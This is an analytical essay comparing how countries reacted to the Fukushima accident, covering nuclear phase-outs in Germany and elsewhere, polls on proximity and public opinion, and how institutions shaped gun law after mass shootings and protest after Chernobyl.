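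In Britain the process stopped at the first step. Environmental groups opposed nuclear power but put most of their effort into campaigning against fossil fuels. Labour, now the largest opposition party, had begun the plans for new reactors while in government, so it had no reason to attack them. The Liberal Democrats had opposed nuclear power in the 2010 election, but they were now the junior partner in a coalition that had agreed to allow it.

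Italy shows how much having a vote already planned can matter after a disaster. Opponents of Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi had secured a referendum on nuclear power before the accident. Such votes count in Italy only if more than half of the electorate takes part, and none had reached that turnout since 1995. Fukushima probably increased turnout, but so did anger at Berlusconi, who lost three other questions on the same day. Bratt (2012), in *The Global Political Aftershocks of the Fukushima-Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, attributes the result to both.

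Japan is a harder test of the second step. Satoh and Nagayoshi, in *Changed Public Opinion, Changed Advocacy, and Unchanged Policy*, found that opinion and campaigning both shifted against nuclear power while policy stayed the same. This may be because campaigners lacked a political ally who stayed in office. Kim (2017) stresses that anti-nuclear activists failed to change the outcome of elections. Kim also points to Japan's heavy spending on mastering the whole nuclear fuel cycle, which made alternatives harder to develop and an exit more expensive.

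Bernardi and colleagues offer their two steps as hypotheses for future research. They derived them from these 12 countries, so a good fit with the same countries is not independent evidence. A fair test would also need to count political allies as they stood before the accident, because parties can change sides afterward. Merkel's party opposed the phase-out on 10 March but was sponsoring it by June. A researcher who counts allies at the end of the process will therefore find more of them where policy changed.

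### Why Germany and not Britain?

In 2011, Bettina Wittneben gave five reasons for Germany's strong reaction to Fukushima: elections were near, the media covered nuclear power intensely, Germans felt culturally close to the Japanese, the country had a long history of resistance to nuclear power, and people increasingly trusted renewable energy. Skea and colleagues considered four of these reasons alongside a broader comparison of Britain, Germany and Japan.

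Elections explain the speed of Merkel's reversal better than its permanence. Baden-Württemberg, which her Christian Democrats had governed since 1953, voted on 27 March. The party lost, and the state got Germany's first Green premier. If Merkel had only wanted to win that election, she could have let the three-month suspension lapse in June. According to Skea and colleagues, party leaders also feared that a pro-nuclear position would rule out any future coalition with the Greens, and that reason still applied after the defeat. France also had a presidential election in 2012, but the winner later weakened a nuclear promise made during the campaign.

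Media coverage differed greatly between Germany and France. Hoffman and Durlak cite a count of newspaper stories published between 28 February and 10 April 2011, in which German papers connected the accident to German plants 211 times and French papers connected it to French plants 50 times. But journalists report what politicians and protesters are arguing about, so some of this coverage resulted from the election and the movement and was not a wholly separate cause.

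The accounts openly disagree about whether Germany's cultural closeness to Japan mattered. Skea and colleagues set it aside because it hardly came up in the German debate. Hoffman and Durlak treat it as one of the main causes, and trace German-Japanese ties back to the legal advisers Japan hired in the nineteenth century. But their own evidence suggests a simpler explanation. The Green leaders argued that nuclear power was uncontrollable "even in a high-tech country like Japan", a claim about engineering that doesn't depend on shared history and that British campaigners could also have made.

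The remaining factors are the anti-nuclear movement and renewable energy. The movement had produced the Green party by the early 1980s, gained strength from the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and helped bring about the first phase-out. Renewables made leaving nuclear power look practical. In 1991, 60 per cent of Germans expected nuclear power to be a major energy source 30 years later, but by 2004 only 26 per cent did. Skea and colleagues think the most important of the five factors was probably that nuclear power no longer seemed necessary. They argue that Germans had never much liked it, but that many had put up with it because they saw no alternative.

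Renewables are hard to treat as the main cause of Germany's phase-out. In 2010 Merkel's government had concluded that wind and solar power could not meet German demand, and nothing about either changed between then and March 2011. The growth of renewables made a phase-out easier to carry out and defend, but it doesn't explain why Merkel rejected the argument for one in autumn 2010 and accepted it the following spring.

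The explanation for Britain is also incomplete. Skea and colleagues believe that Weightman's quick, independent review helped to prevent a decisive turn in public opinion, but they rate the German regulator as equally independent, and Germany's technical review was also reassuring. Britain had little organised opposition to nuclear power, so a trusted regulator may have been enough to calm the public. That was not enough in Germany, where opponents were already protesting in the streets.

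### What a handful of countries can settle

Skea and colleagues used their own judgement to rate the three countries on ten characteristics that might make a government keep or reject nuclear power. Six of these characteristics are enough to show the difficulty.

| Characteristic | Japan | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to nuclear accidents and weapons | High | High | Low |
| Has nuclear weapons | No | No | Yes |
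| Independence of the regulator | Low | High | High |
| Strength of the anti-nuclear movement | Low | High | Medium |
| Perceived availability of alternatives | Low | High | Low |
| Electricity links with other countries | Low | High | Low |

When Skea and colleagues wrote, Japan had just announced a phase-out, so they had to explain why Germany and Japan were leaving nuclear power and Britain was not. The first two rows explain that difference well, so they emphasised that Britain, the only one of the three with nuclear weapons, had trusted institutions and less anxiety about nuclear risk.

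Japan then changed course, which moved it from one column of results to the other. The ratings haven't changed, but the best explanation has. The last three rows now best explain why Germany closed its reactors for good and the other two countries did not. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement, plausible alternatives and neighbours that could trade electricity with it.

Skea and colleagues give Japan a "yes" on one of the four remaining characteristics, the existence of plans for a phase-out, although Japan was planning to expand nuclear power before the accident. The rating makes sense only if they counted the 2012 strategy, which is part of what they are trying to explain.

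Comparing more countries helps, but less than one would hope. Five factors that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and 12 countries can cover at most 12 of them. Bernardi and colleagues use only three conditions in their second step, which makes eight combinations, so their account is easier to test. Additional countries can also rule out some explanations. France and China, like Britain, have nuclear weapons and kept their reactors, but Bratt notes that South Korea and Canada also kept theirs without having nuclear weapons, so such weapons can't be a requirement for staying with nuclear power.

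Although the accounts list different factors, all of them give weight to what was in place before March 2011, whether a movement, a debate or a set of alternatives. Bratt states this most strongly, arguing that the accident accentuated existing political and economic conditions. Hoffman and Durlak put more weight on persuasion after the event, especially by the Ethics Commission. But Merkel had already halted the oldest reactors when the commission began its work, and German supporters of nuclear power complained that she had created it to justify a decision already made. The commission seems to have had more effect on how she defended the phase-out than on the decision to adopt it.

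Some changes in nuclear policy after 2011 had little to do with the accident or the politics around it. In its 2017 review of national policies, *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, tried to separate the effects of the accident from those of electricity markets, the difficulty of financing reactors, and competition from gas, coal and renewables. Safety requirements generally rose around the world, but national policies ranged from faster phase-outs to continued expansion. By 2012, the main obstacle to new reactors in Britain was that companies doubted they could make money from them, after construction had gone badly in France and Finland. A researcher who counted only finished plants might wrongly conclude that Fukushima had frightened the British government.

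### A new decision or an old one?

In 2000 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the electricity industry to phase out nuclear power, and parliament made the agreement law in 2002. The law banned new plants and limited existing ones to the equivalent of 32 years of operation. In late 2010 Merkel's coalition kept the phase-out but postponed it, giving the seven oldest reactors eight more years each and the other ten reactors 14 more years each.

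Before the extension, according to Skea and colleagues, the 17 reactors had a total of 67 years of operation left, averaging about four years each. The extension raised the total to 263 years, or more than 15 each. The 2011 law removed the extra years and added fixed closing dates.

The accident changed German policy enormously compared with that of February 2011, but rather little compared with the law of 2002. In response, Germany closed eight reactors at once and replaced flexible allowances with a timetable, yet nuclear power ended at roughly the point that Schröder's government had intended. Skea and colleagues describe the result as more or less a return to the earlier policy.

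Uekoetter (2012) calls the 2011 decision the final step in a long farewell. *Energy Justice and Policy Change* (McCauley, Brown and colleagues, 2018) identifies Chernobyl, rather than Fukushima, as the critical juncture in the German phase-out. This is plausible, since fallout from Chernobyl reached Germany and left many people permanently opposed to nuclear power. But an accident in 1986 can't explain why a German government extended the lives of its reactors in 2010 and shortened them six months later.

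Without Fukushima, a compromise that kept some German reactors running into the 2030s seems at least as likely as a full return to the 2002 phase-out law. The Social Democrats and Greens had promised to repeal the extension, and most voters disliked it, but the two parties would still have needed to win an election, and Merkel won easily in 2013. She might have won less easily with an unpopular nuclear policy, so that result isn't conclusive.

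Fukushima's clearest effect in Germany was to bring the parties into agreement. Only one side of German politics had supported the first phase-out, and the other side undid much of it within a year of winning a majority. After June 2011 every major party supported closure, so utilities could no longer wait for a friendlier government. The German case resembles the *Exxon Valdez* spill, where a proposal also existed before the accident and lacked only the votes to pass.

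Much the same happened in other countries that turned away from nuclear power, where opposition to it predated 2011. Italians had voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl. Belgium had passed a phase-out law in 2003, softened it in 2009 and returned to it in late 2011. Switzerland is a partial exception, because its government had been considering applications for new reactors, although Swiss voters had imposed a ten-year halt on construction in 1990. Governments with no earlier phase-out to return to, such as Britain's and China's, usually reviewed their safety rules and continued with nuclear power.

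### The position in 2026

The last three German reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because Russia had cut gas supplies to Europe after invading Ukraine. Over the same period, most of the other countries that had turned away from nuclear power began to return to it.

Japan restarted its first reactor under new safety rules in August 2015, and 14 were back in service by the end of 2024. In February 2025 the government dropped its stated aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible. In January 2026 Tepco, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the company's first restart since the accident.

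European policy moved back toward nuclear power slowly at first, then quickly. On the tenth anniversary of the accident, Jeremy Gordon reported in a nuclear industry magazine that Germany and Switzerland were still committed to their phase-outs, that opinion was shifting in Italy, and that France was considering six new reactors. France announced those six in 2022 and a year later abolished the 50 per cent target, having closed only two reactors while it was in force. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. That year the Italian cabinet approved a bill to allow nuclear power again, and the Swiss government asked parliament to lift its ban on new plants.

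Spain may be the next country to turn back toward nuclear power. It had planned since 2019 to close its reactors, partly following Germany's example. Conservative parties won the general election of 29 November 2026, though the election was not mainly about energy. According to Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026), pro-nuclear parties will probably lead the next government.

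Britain and China have kept the nuclear policies they had in 2011. Britain is building one large plant at Hinkley Point and in July 2025 committed to a second, at Sizewell. China approved ten more reactors in April 2025 alone.

The split between Germany and Britain has lasted, but most of the other countries that followed Germany have since moved away from its policy. Gas became scarce and expensive, and governments began to worry more about energy supplies than about accidents, though nobody had shown that Fukushima was less serious than people thought. This fits Bratt's view that the accident did not change the basic reasons for and against nuclear power. It also suggests that some governments changed their policy in 2011 without much changing their minds about what they would do if energy ran short.

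The speed of closure also mattered. Switzerland and Belgium had chosen slow exits, so they still had working reactors when the gas crisis came and could change policy by keeping them running. Germany had only three left. Closed plants are hard to restart because their staff leave, their licences lapse and workers begin to dismantle them.

Some Germans want to restart closed reactors. In June 2026, former plant managers wrote to Chancellor Friedrich Merz that the most recently closed ones could run again, as World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports. They relied on a study, co-written by a pro-nuclear group, which claims that up to 14 reactors could be modernised if dismantling stops in January 2027. The managers admit that the plants' owners have no interest in reopening them under current rules. The government also wants to buy into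 the uranium-enrichment company Urenco, according to taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026), but probably in part for military purposes. Meanwhile, demolition continues, and a government report summarised in the Bundestag's *Bericht zum Rückbau von Atomkraftwerken vorgelegt* (2026) concluded in late November that the operators can meet their dismantling obligations for the next three financial years.

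## Does being close to a disaster make a country react more strongly?

After Fukushima, people in the countries nearest Japan turned against nuclear power more sharply than most, but their governments were not clearly more likely to give it up. Germany, almost 9,000 kilometres away, closed its reactors, while China, much nearer, kept building new ones. Geographic distance is only one kind of closeness to a disaster, and it is easy to confuse with the others.

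### Three kinds of proximity

Geographic proximity matters most when the harm can travel. Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018), in *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, summarise a review of European opinion after Chernobyl, which found that changes in attitudes varied with the dose of radioactive fallout. Attitudes changed more among people in contaminated areas, pregnant women and Swedish farmers.

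Living near a disaster can also affect people it does not harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans who lived closer to the World Trade Center thought further terrorism was more likely than those who lived farther away did. But people near a disaster may depend on the industry that caused it. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010, people in regions of the United States that relied more on oil became more favourable to drilling than people in other regions did.

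Technological proximity means using the same design or equipment. Spain is farther from Fukushima than Germany, but its Garoña plant had an American boiling-water reactor of the same early model as Fukushima's first unit. Most British reactors, by contrast, used gas instead of water for cooling.

Circumstantial proximity is people's belief that "it could happen here" because their own country has hazards, regulators or plans like those of the country where the disaster happened. This is a judgement, so people in the same country can disagree. A Swiss engineer might see Japan as very different because Switzerland has no coast, while a Swiss voter might see the two countries as similar because both are rich, orderly and proud of their engineering.

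In 2010 the political scientists Daniel Nohrstedt and Christopher Weible argued more generally that a crisis can be close to a policy field as well as geographically close. They called this "policy proximity", the degree to which two fields share laws, instruments, ideas and symbols. The argument starts from the overlap between policy fields, as Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) explain in *The advocacy coalition framework*. Local water policy, for example, is part of regional and national water policy and also touches transport. A crisis in one field can therefore give campaigners an opening in another. By the same reasoning, a reactor accident in Japan is close to nuclear regulators everywhere, because they work with similar rules and concepts, but remote from Japan's own policy on schools.

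Researchers usually judge proximity after policies have changed, which weakens the idea. Knill, Steinebach and Buitkamp (2022), in *Analysing Policy Proximity through media reporting*, complain that scholars call two fields close because they changed together, then use that closeness to explain the change. They instead measured proximity independently, by recording which of 20 policy issues appeared together in about 27,000 items on Germany's main television news.

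Fernández-i-Marín, Hurka and colleagues (2019), in *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change*, compared how economic crises in 13 European countries affected policy fields more or less closely related to the economy. In the remote fields, a crisis made large changes rarer and small adjustments more common, but the few large changes were extreme. So a crisis can affect a remote field by crowding it off the agenda.

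Comparisons of countries can become circular in the same way. If a researcher calls Germany "close" to Fukushima because Germans reacted strongly, that closeness cannot explain the reaction. Distance in kilometres, the number of reactors a country was running and whether it was building more avoid this problem because they were all settled before the accident.

### One poll and two opposite answers

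Between 21 March and 10 April 2011, the polling network WIN-Gallup International asked people in 47 countries whether they favoured nuclear power, and whether they had favoured it before the earthquake. The difference between the two answers is an estimate of how much the accident changed opinion. Two teams analysed this poll and reached opposite conclusions about distance.

Kim, Kim and Kim (2013), in *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance*, modelled the answers from 42 countries and found that support for nuclear power fell more in countries farther from Japan. They suggested that people far away got less complete information and were more frightened as a result. Support also fell more where the press was less free and where nuclear power supplied a smaller share of energy.

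Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017), in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, used 23,331 respondents from 41 countries in the same poll. Support fell from 51 to 46.5 per cent overall. Their model took into account that people in the same country tend to resemble each other. Without this adjustment, thousands of respondents count as separate tests of something that varies only between 41 countries, so a chance difference can easily look significant. They could not tell how the earlier team had dealt with this.

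They found that support fell more in countries closer to Japan. Their model's estimates, converted from a logarithmic scale, imply that the accident reduced a person's odds of supporting nuclear power by about 78 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Finland and 30 per cent in Brazil. National support fell much less than those odds suggest, by 14 percentage points in China, because most people held their views too firmly to switch sides.

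The result depends on very few countries. When Latré and colleagues removed China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam, distance no longer had a significant effect. A group of Asian countries reacted strongly, and distance explained little among the rest. The largest fall in support in the sample, 19 points, was in Iraq, at the other end of Asia.

The strong reaction near Japan may have several causes. People there had more reason to fear radiation if the damaged reactors got worse. Some of their countries also faced earthquakes and tsunamis, and several were building or considering reactors of their own. Before the accident, 84 per cent of Chinese respondents and 87 per cent of South Koreans had supported nuclear power, by their own account, so more people there could turn against it. The findings held in a check that excluded everyone who had held a strong view on the same side throughout,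 but that check can't separate fear of fallout from fear of a similar accident at home.

Support for nuclear power fell by similar amounts in countries with and without reactors. Neither the share of energy from reactors nor, overall, press freedom made a difference to the fall. Support did fall more in the nine countries that were building reactors, which Latré and colleagues take as a sign that nuclear power was already a subject of debate there. But this effect disappeared when they removed China and Russia, or when they used all four answers (from strongly opposed to strongly in favour) instead of just two. Their abstract lists both new building and distance as findings, but the evidence for new building is weaker.

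These national characteristics were much better at explaining how many people supported nuclear power in the first place. Countries with reactors had more supporters both before and after the accident, so high support in a poll from April 2011 does not show that people in a nuclear country reacted calmly.

Both teams relied on people's memories of their own opinions. The poll asked for the earlier view last, after questions about the tsunami and the reactor accident, which could have led people to exaggerate how much their views had changed. The choice of countries also affected the results. Kim and colleagues included Morocco, where support supposedly rose by 20 points, and left out Germany, while Latré and colleagues included Germany and left out Morocco.

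### Polls from before and after the accident

Bauer and colleagues avoided the memory problem by using polls that recorded opinions at the time, mostly between 1996 and 2016. They repeated Kim and colleagues' analysis for 28 countries, leaving out Japan, and found no significant effect of distance. Their text contradicts itself on the direction of the effect, but the effect was weak enough to be chance. When they added Japan, distance became significant, so the result again depended on one country.

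They conclude that factors of this kind, except dependence on nuclear energy, explain little. Even that exception looks doubtful. In their figures, having any reactors reduced the expected fall in support by 62 points on a scale from −100 to +100, but the share of energy from reactors had no significant effect, and longer experience of running reactors made the fall larger. Together, the estimates for having reactors and for experience imply that support would fall only a few points less in a country with 40 years' experience than in a country with no reactors.

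| | Kim and colleagues | Latré and colleagues | Bauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measure of change** | Remembered opinion, 42 countries | Remembered opinion, 41 countries | Polls before and after, 28 countries |
| **Distance** | Larger falls farther away | Larger falls nearby, because of a few Asian countries | No significant effect |
| **Nuclear power** | Smaller falls where its share was higher | No effect | Smaller falls in countries with reactors, larger ones with long experience |
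| **Press freedom** | Larger falls where the press was less free | No effect overall | Smaller falls where the press was less free |

A country's reaction to Chernobyl was a better predictor of its reaction to Fukushima. In the 11 countries with enough data, the falls in support after the two accidents had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. With so few countries, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.5. Support fell most in Italy both times. Bauer and colleagues attribute the pattern to cultural memory, a stock of shared images and stories that people use to interpret a new event. A lasting feature of each country, such as a strong anti-nuclear movement, could also produce it. Reactions to the Three Mile Island accident did not predict reactions to Fukushima.

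*Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures* (Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon, 2013) compares surveys from Japan, where the accident happened, with surveys from Britain, which was far away. It uses three British surveys, from 2005, 2010 and August 2011, and two Japanese ones, from January 2007 and July 2011, each with between about 950 and 2,050 respondents.

After Fukushima, the share of people in Japan who thought existing rules were enough to control nuclear power fell from 19 to 9 per cent. The share willing to accept new plants if they would help against climate change fell from just over 30 per cent to just over 20. Trust was already very low before Fukushima, probably because of earlier accidents, including one at a uranium-processing plant in Tokaimura that killed two workers.

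British opinion of nuclear power hardly moved after Fukushima, and in some respects it became more favourable. About a third of people had a good impression of nuclear power in all three surveys. The share who wanted to replace old plants or build additional ones was 43 per cent in 2005, 46 per cent in 2010 and 44 per cent in 2011. The share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits fell from 36 per cent in 2010 to 28 per cent in 2011. The survey method may partly explain that drop, since only the 2011 survey was done online and twice as many people gave no definite answer. But GlobeScan's *Opposition to nuclear energy grows* (2011), which reports a survey of 23 countries taken that summer, also notes that Fukushima had little effect on opinion in Britain and the United States.

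The American result is hard to reconcile with the idea that countries react more strongly when a disaster involves technology like their own. General Electric, an American company, had designed Fukushima's reactors, and the United States had 23 reactors with the same type of containment. Spain had a reactor of nearly the same design at Garoña, yet it was the only country in Latré and colleagues' sample where support for nuclear power did not fall. Two countries are too few to settle the question, and none of the three comparative studies tested it, because they recorded whether a country had reactors but not which kind.

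### "It couldn't happen here"

Officials who want to keep a policy after a foreign accident can point out that their own equipment or surroundings are different. After Chernobyl, Western governments and nuclear companies stressed that the reactor was a different type from most of theirs. The Soviet RBMK used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the reaction going, so the reaction sped up when the water boiled. In most Western reactors, water both cools the fuel and sustains the reaction, so the reaction dies down if the water boils away. Western plants also generally had stronger containment.

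After Fukushima, European governments, including Britain's, emphasized the tsunami's role in the accident. In Finland, a long tradition of treating Finnish nuclear power as exceptional helped people continue to distinguish clearly between Japanese technology and their own, according to case studies that Bauer and colleagues cite.

Discounting an accident in this way is sound if the difference breaks the chain of causes that led to it, and if the argument isn't extended to accidents with other causes. The RBMK argument meets the first condition because a power surge like the one that destroyed the Chernobyl reactor was far less likely in a Western plant. But it does not show that Western reactors could not melt down at all. A reactor of Western design can still melt if it loses cooling, as happened at Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

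The tsunami argument has the same limit. A river flood, a fire or a storm could cut off a plant's power in a country with no tsunamis. In an invented example, suppose that an inland plant has a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of losing all its power, and that engineers used to think only 1 such failure in 100 would end in a meltdown. The yearly risk of a meltdown is then 1 in 5 million. If a foreign accident persuades the engineers that the true figure is 1 failure in 2, the risk rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 100,000. The plant's managers would be right that no tsunami could reach them, but they would still have badly underestimated the danger.

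Later evidence about the causes also weakened the argument. Poortinga and colleagues point out that the British regulator gave its reassurance before two Japanese investigations concluded that the disaster was man-made. The investigations found that the operator, the government and the regulators could have foreseen the direct causes and had neglected basic safety. A country without tsunamis may still have a complacent regulator. The independence of Britain's regulator is a relevant difference, but it is harder to verify than a difference in geography.

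A reason for discounting a disaster looks more like an excuse when officials decide to discount it before they know what happened. Latré and colleagues, citing a report in the *Guardian*, note that British officials and the nuclear industry worked together soon after the Fukushima accident on a public relations strategy to stop it from undermining support for new plants. The argument about tsunamis may still be right, but this early planning means the government would probably have found some argument whatever the cause.

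A government's next actions are a better guide to its sincerity. The British regulator asked operators to review flood protection and backup power, and the European Union put its reactors through "stress tests". Officials would have had no reason to spend money on improvements if they truly believed that the accident had no bearing on their own plants. They therefore discounted the accident selectively, doing so to defend the decision to have nuclear power, while their engineers accepted that the accident had lessons for how to run the plants.

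Members of the public also discount accidents in this way. Research after Chernobyl found that people's attitudes to nuclear power were closely related to whether they blamed Chernobyl's RBMK reactor and its operation or nuclear technology in general. Poortinga and colleagues suggest this research may help explain why the British public stayed calm in 2011. It's unclear whether blaming the RBMK leads people to support nuclear power or existing supporters are more inclined to blame the RBMK.

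### Opinion, policy and recovery

The evidence on proximity and opinion best supports a modest claim, that support for nuclear power fell most clearly in Japan and several nearby countries. Technological proximity has no demonstrated effect on opinion, and the evidence on circumstantial proximity is mixed. Bauer and colleagues cite Eiji Yamamura's (2012) finding that people thought a nuclear accident more likely if their country had a history of technological disasters, while a history of natural disasters made no difference. Natural disasters should have mattered more if people had been considering whether a tsunami could hit their own reactors.

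None of this carries over neatly to national policy. Latré and colleagues observe that opinion turned sharply in Germany, Russia and China, but of the three only Germany gave up nuclear power. Meissner lists four places where Fukushima led to a phase-out. South Korea and Taiwan are close to Japan, while Germany and Switzerland are far away. South Korea did not adopt its phase-out until 2017, under a new president, and the next president dropped it. The domestic conditions that Bernardi and colleagues identified, such as strong protest and powerful political allies, explain the decision to keep or abandon nuclear power better than any measure of distance does.

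Technological proximity seems to matter more for technical rules. In March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered better venting systems for reactors with the same type of containment as Fukushima's or a closely related type. The Soviet Union modified its remaining RBMKs after Chernobyl and kept them running. In both cases the country with the faulty design had the most specific repairs to make and kept using the technology.

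Circumstantial proximity might predict the larger decisions better if researchers could measure it in advance. German politicians stressed Japan's similarities to Germany, while British ministers stressed its differences from Britain. Hermwille argues that national narratives about nuclear power helped determine how Germany, Britain and Japan responded. But politicians often decide what they want to do before choosing which resemblance to emphasise, so their speeches are poor evidence that the resemblance caused the decision.

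Public opinion often recovers within a year or two, though not everywhere. A 24-country poll by the research company Ipsos MORI, reported by NS Energy, found that support for nuclear power had risen in 21 countries since April 2011. The largest gain was in the United States, where net support (supporters minus opponents) rose by 36 points. That gain is less dramatic than it sounds, because a person who switches sides counts twice and the baseline poll was taken in the first weeks of alarm. Net support had fallen further in Japan, Poland and Spain. Spaniards had seemed unmoved in the first weeks, so a single early poll can be a poor guide to a country's reaction.

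The recovery in support looks less certain over a longer period. After Chernobyl, opposition in Europe rose and then eased, but worldwide support took until the 2000s to rebuild, and in Bauer and colleagues' polls it was declining again between 2011 and 2016. Some countries acted before anyone could know whether the change in opinion would last, as Germany did when its parliament voted for the phase-out.

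## How do institutions and economic stakes shape a country's reaction?

Institutions determine who can change a policy after a disaster and who can block the change. Whether those people want the change depends less on institutions than on party competition, regulators' habits, and how much the country earns from the industry at fault.

Much of the evidence on veto points and parties comes from gun law after mass shootings. It is weaker than the evidence from Fukushima, a single event that many governments watched, because it compares similar but separate events in different countries. The shootings differed in weapons, victims and death toll, and each government was reacting to deaths at home.

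### Gun law after four mass shootings

| Shooting | Deaths | Who had to agree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunblane, Britain, March 1996 | 16 children and a teacher | In practice, a majority of the House of Commons | Parliament bans most handguns in February 1997 and the rest in November |
| Port Arthur, Australia, April 1996 | 35 | The federal government, six states and two territories | All agree within 12 days to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns |
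| Sandy Hook, United States, December 2012 | 20 children and six staff | The House, 60 of 100 senators and the president | The Senate rejects wider background checks in April 2013 |
| Christchurch, New Zealand, March 2019 | 51 | A parliament with one chamber | Parliament bans most semi-automatic weapons after 26 days, by 119 votes to 1 |

Veto points seem to explain why the United States reacted differently to mass shootings than Britain and New Zealand did. After Sandy Hook, a proposal in Congress would have extended background checks to sales at gun shows and online, and about nine in ten Americans supported it in polls. It won 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, and the Republican House would probably have rejected it anyway. State legislatures faced fewer obstacles. New York tightened its gun law within five weeks of the shooting, and Connecticut, where it happened, did so the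 following April.

Australia is the exception. Its states controlled gun law, so Prime Minister John Howard needed the consent of eight other governments. He had just won a large majority, the Labor opposition supported him, and he threatened a referendum to take over the states' powers. He also led the conservative coalition that many rural gun owners had voted for, so they had no major party to defend them. New Zealand's main conservative party also voted for the ban there, but in the US Senate only four of 45 Republicans supported the background checks.

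### Unity, campaigns and elections

Hurka and Nebel (2013) examined how the structure of public debate affects the policy outcome. They compared Dunblane with the 2001 shooting in Zug, Switzerland, where a man killed 14 people in a regional parliament, and the 2002 shooting in Erfurt, Germany, where a former pupil killed 16 people at a school. Using two newspapers from each country, they recorded who offered which explanation or remedy and mapped who agreed with whom.

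A comparison of Britain, Germany and Switzerland examined whether the defenders of existing gun law stuck together and how many possible causes competed for attention. In Britain, the defenders were divided, most people blamed guns, and Parliament made major changes to the law. Germany's defenders were also divided, but people disagreed about the cause, and the changes were smaller. In Switzerland, the defenders stayed united, and the law did not change.

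Three cases are too few to separate two causes. Hurka (2017), in *Rampage Shootings and Gun Control*, later studied 17 shootings in Western Europe between 1990 and 2010. Twelve started a political debate about gun control, and about half of those led fairly directly to new rules. The number of competing explanations mattered little. After a taxi driver killed 12 people in Cumbria in 2010, British politicians talked almost entirely about gun licences, yet the law did not change.

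Unity among the defenders mattered more, and sustained public campaigning mattered most. After Dunblane, the Snowdrop Campaign collected 750,000 signatures for a complete handgun ban. John Major's Conservative government had not wanted sweeping reform, and the official inquiry did not recommend a ban. Under pressure, the government proposed a partial ban, which passed with opposition votes although 63 Conservatives voted against it. After Cumbria, the Conservatives opposed hasty legislation and no comparable campaign appeared.

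Campaigns depend partly on the political situation, because people are more likely to join one they expect to succeed. Hurka suggests that no broad movement formed after a 2010 shooting in Lörrach, Germany, because the government was so firmly opposed to change. The type of weapon may matter as well. In the cases he studied, shootings with handguns always led to a debate about gun law, while shootings with hunting rifles or shotguns rarely had political consequences. Far more Europeans own hunting guns than handguns, so stricter rules for hunting guns would affect more voters.

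Party competition also influenced how far the British reform went. The Conservatives had exempted small-calibre pistols kept at gun clubs. Labour won the election of May 1997 and banned those too, although there had been no new shooting.

The evidence on election timing is contradictory. Boin and colleagues concluded from their fifteen crises that reform was more likely when an election was near. Hurka found that parties tended to avoid the gun issue just before an election, especially after smaller shootings, perhaps because they feared appearing to exploit grief. When the next election was far off and a Green party sat in parliament, even a smaller shooting could start a debate. Shootings with many deaths and heavy press coverage became political regardless. An approaching election may therefore discourage parties from raising a minor event but force them to respond to a major one.

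### Do fewer veto points mean faster change?

Britain had the same institutions in 2010 as it had after the Dunblane shooting in 1996, but it didn't change its gun laws after the Cumbria shootings. In New Zealand, a gunman killed 13 people at Aramoana in 1990, and in 1997 a retired judge, Thomas Thorp, recommended banning military-style semi-automatic weapons and registering all guns. Parliament could have passed both measures in weeks, but it adopted neither until after the Christchurch shootings in 2019.

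Centralised power can also protect a policy from its critics. French protests against nuclear power in the 1970s were as widespread and intense as those elsewhere. But as Resources' *The nuclear power controversy in Western Europe* explains, French courts, parties and local governments gave the protesters no way to influence policy. The government carried out its nuclear programme undeterred.

The number of veto points is a poor guide to whether a reform will pass, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose four bodies can each block a reform, and each has an 80 per cent chance of accepting it. If they decide independently, the reform has a 41 per cent chance of passing (0.8⁴). But after a national tragedy the same public anger reaches all of them, and if they always make the same decision, the chance is 80 per cent. In either case, the reform is more likely to pass than under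 a single government with a 10 per cent chance of wanting it. Australia in 1996 looks like a case of four or more bodies deciding together, and New Zealand before 2019 like one of a single unwilling government.

Veto points may affect the size of a reform more than whether it happens. Hurka reaches this conclusion for Western Europe, where Britain made the most sweeping change but countries that require more compromise, such as Belgium and Germany, also passed reforms. He cautions that Britain was his only example of a government with so few constraints. The United States fits the pattern. In June 2022, a month after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed a modest gun law that introduced closer checks on buyers under 21 and provided money for state programmes.

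Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003) argue that obstacles in political institutions cause long periods without change followed by large jumps, rather than permanent gridlock, because pressure builds until it overcomes the resistance. American gun law has had long periods without change but no large jump at the national level.

Having few veto points is also risky, because a government can reverse a policy as easily as it adopted it. In *Institutions and Investors*, MacIntyre (2001) compared four countries in the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. Policy tended to be rigid where many actors could block decisions and volatile where power was concentrated. Both extremes frightened investors, so the risk of frightening them was lowest for countries in between.

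### Protest after Chernobyl

Unlike the shootings, the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 affected many countries at once. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995) asked whether a sudden shared danger produces similar protest everywhere. They counted anti-nuclear protests between 1975 and 1989 using a national newspaper from each of four countries.

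Protest surged in West Germany. More people joined demonstrations in Switzerland too, though far fewer than in Germany. France had slightly more protests but no more participants, and the Dutch hardly reacted. Differences in fallout can't fully explain this. France and the Netherlands received less radiation on average, but Germany and Switzerland received similar amounts and still reacted differently.

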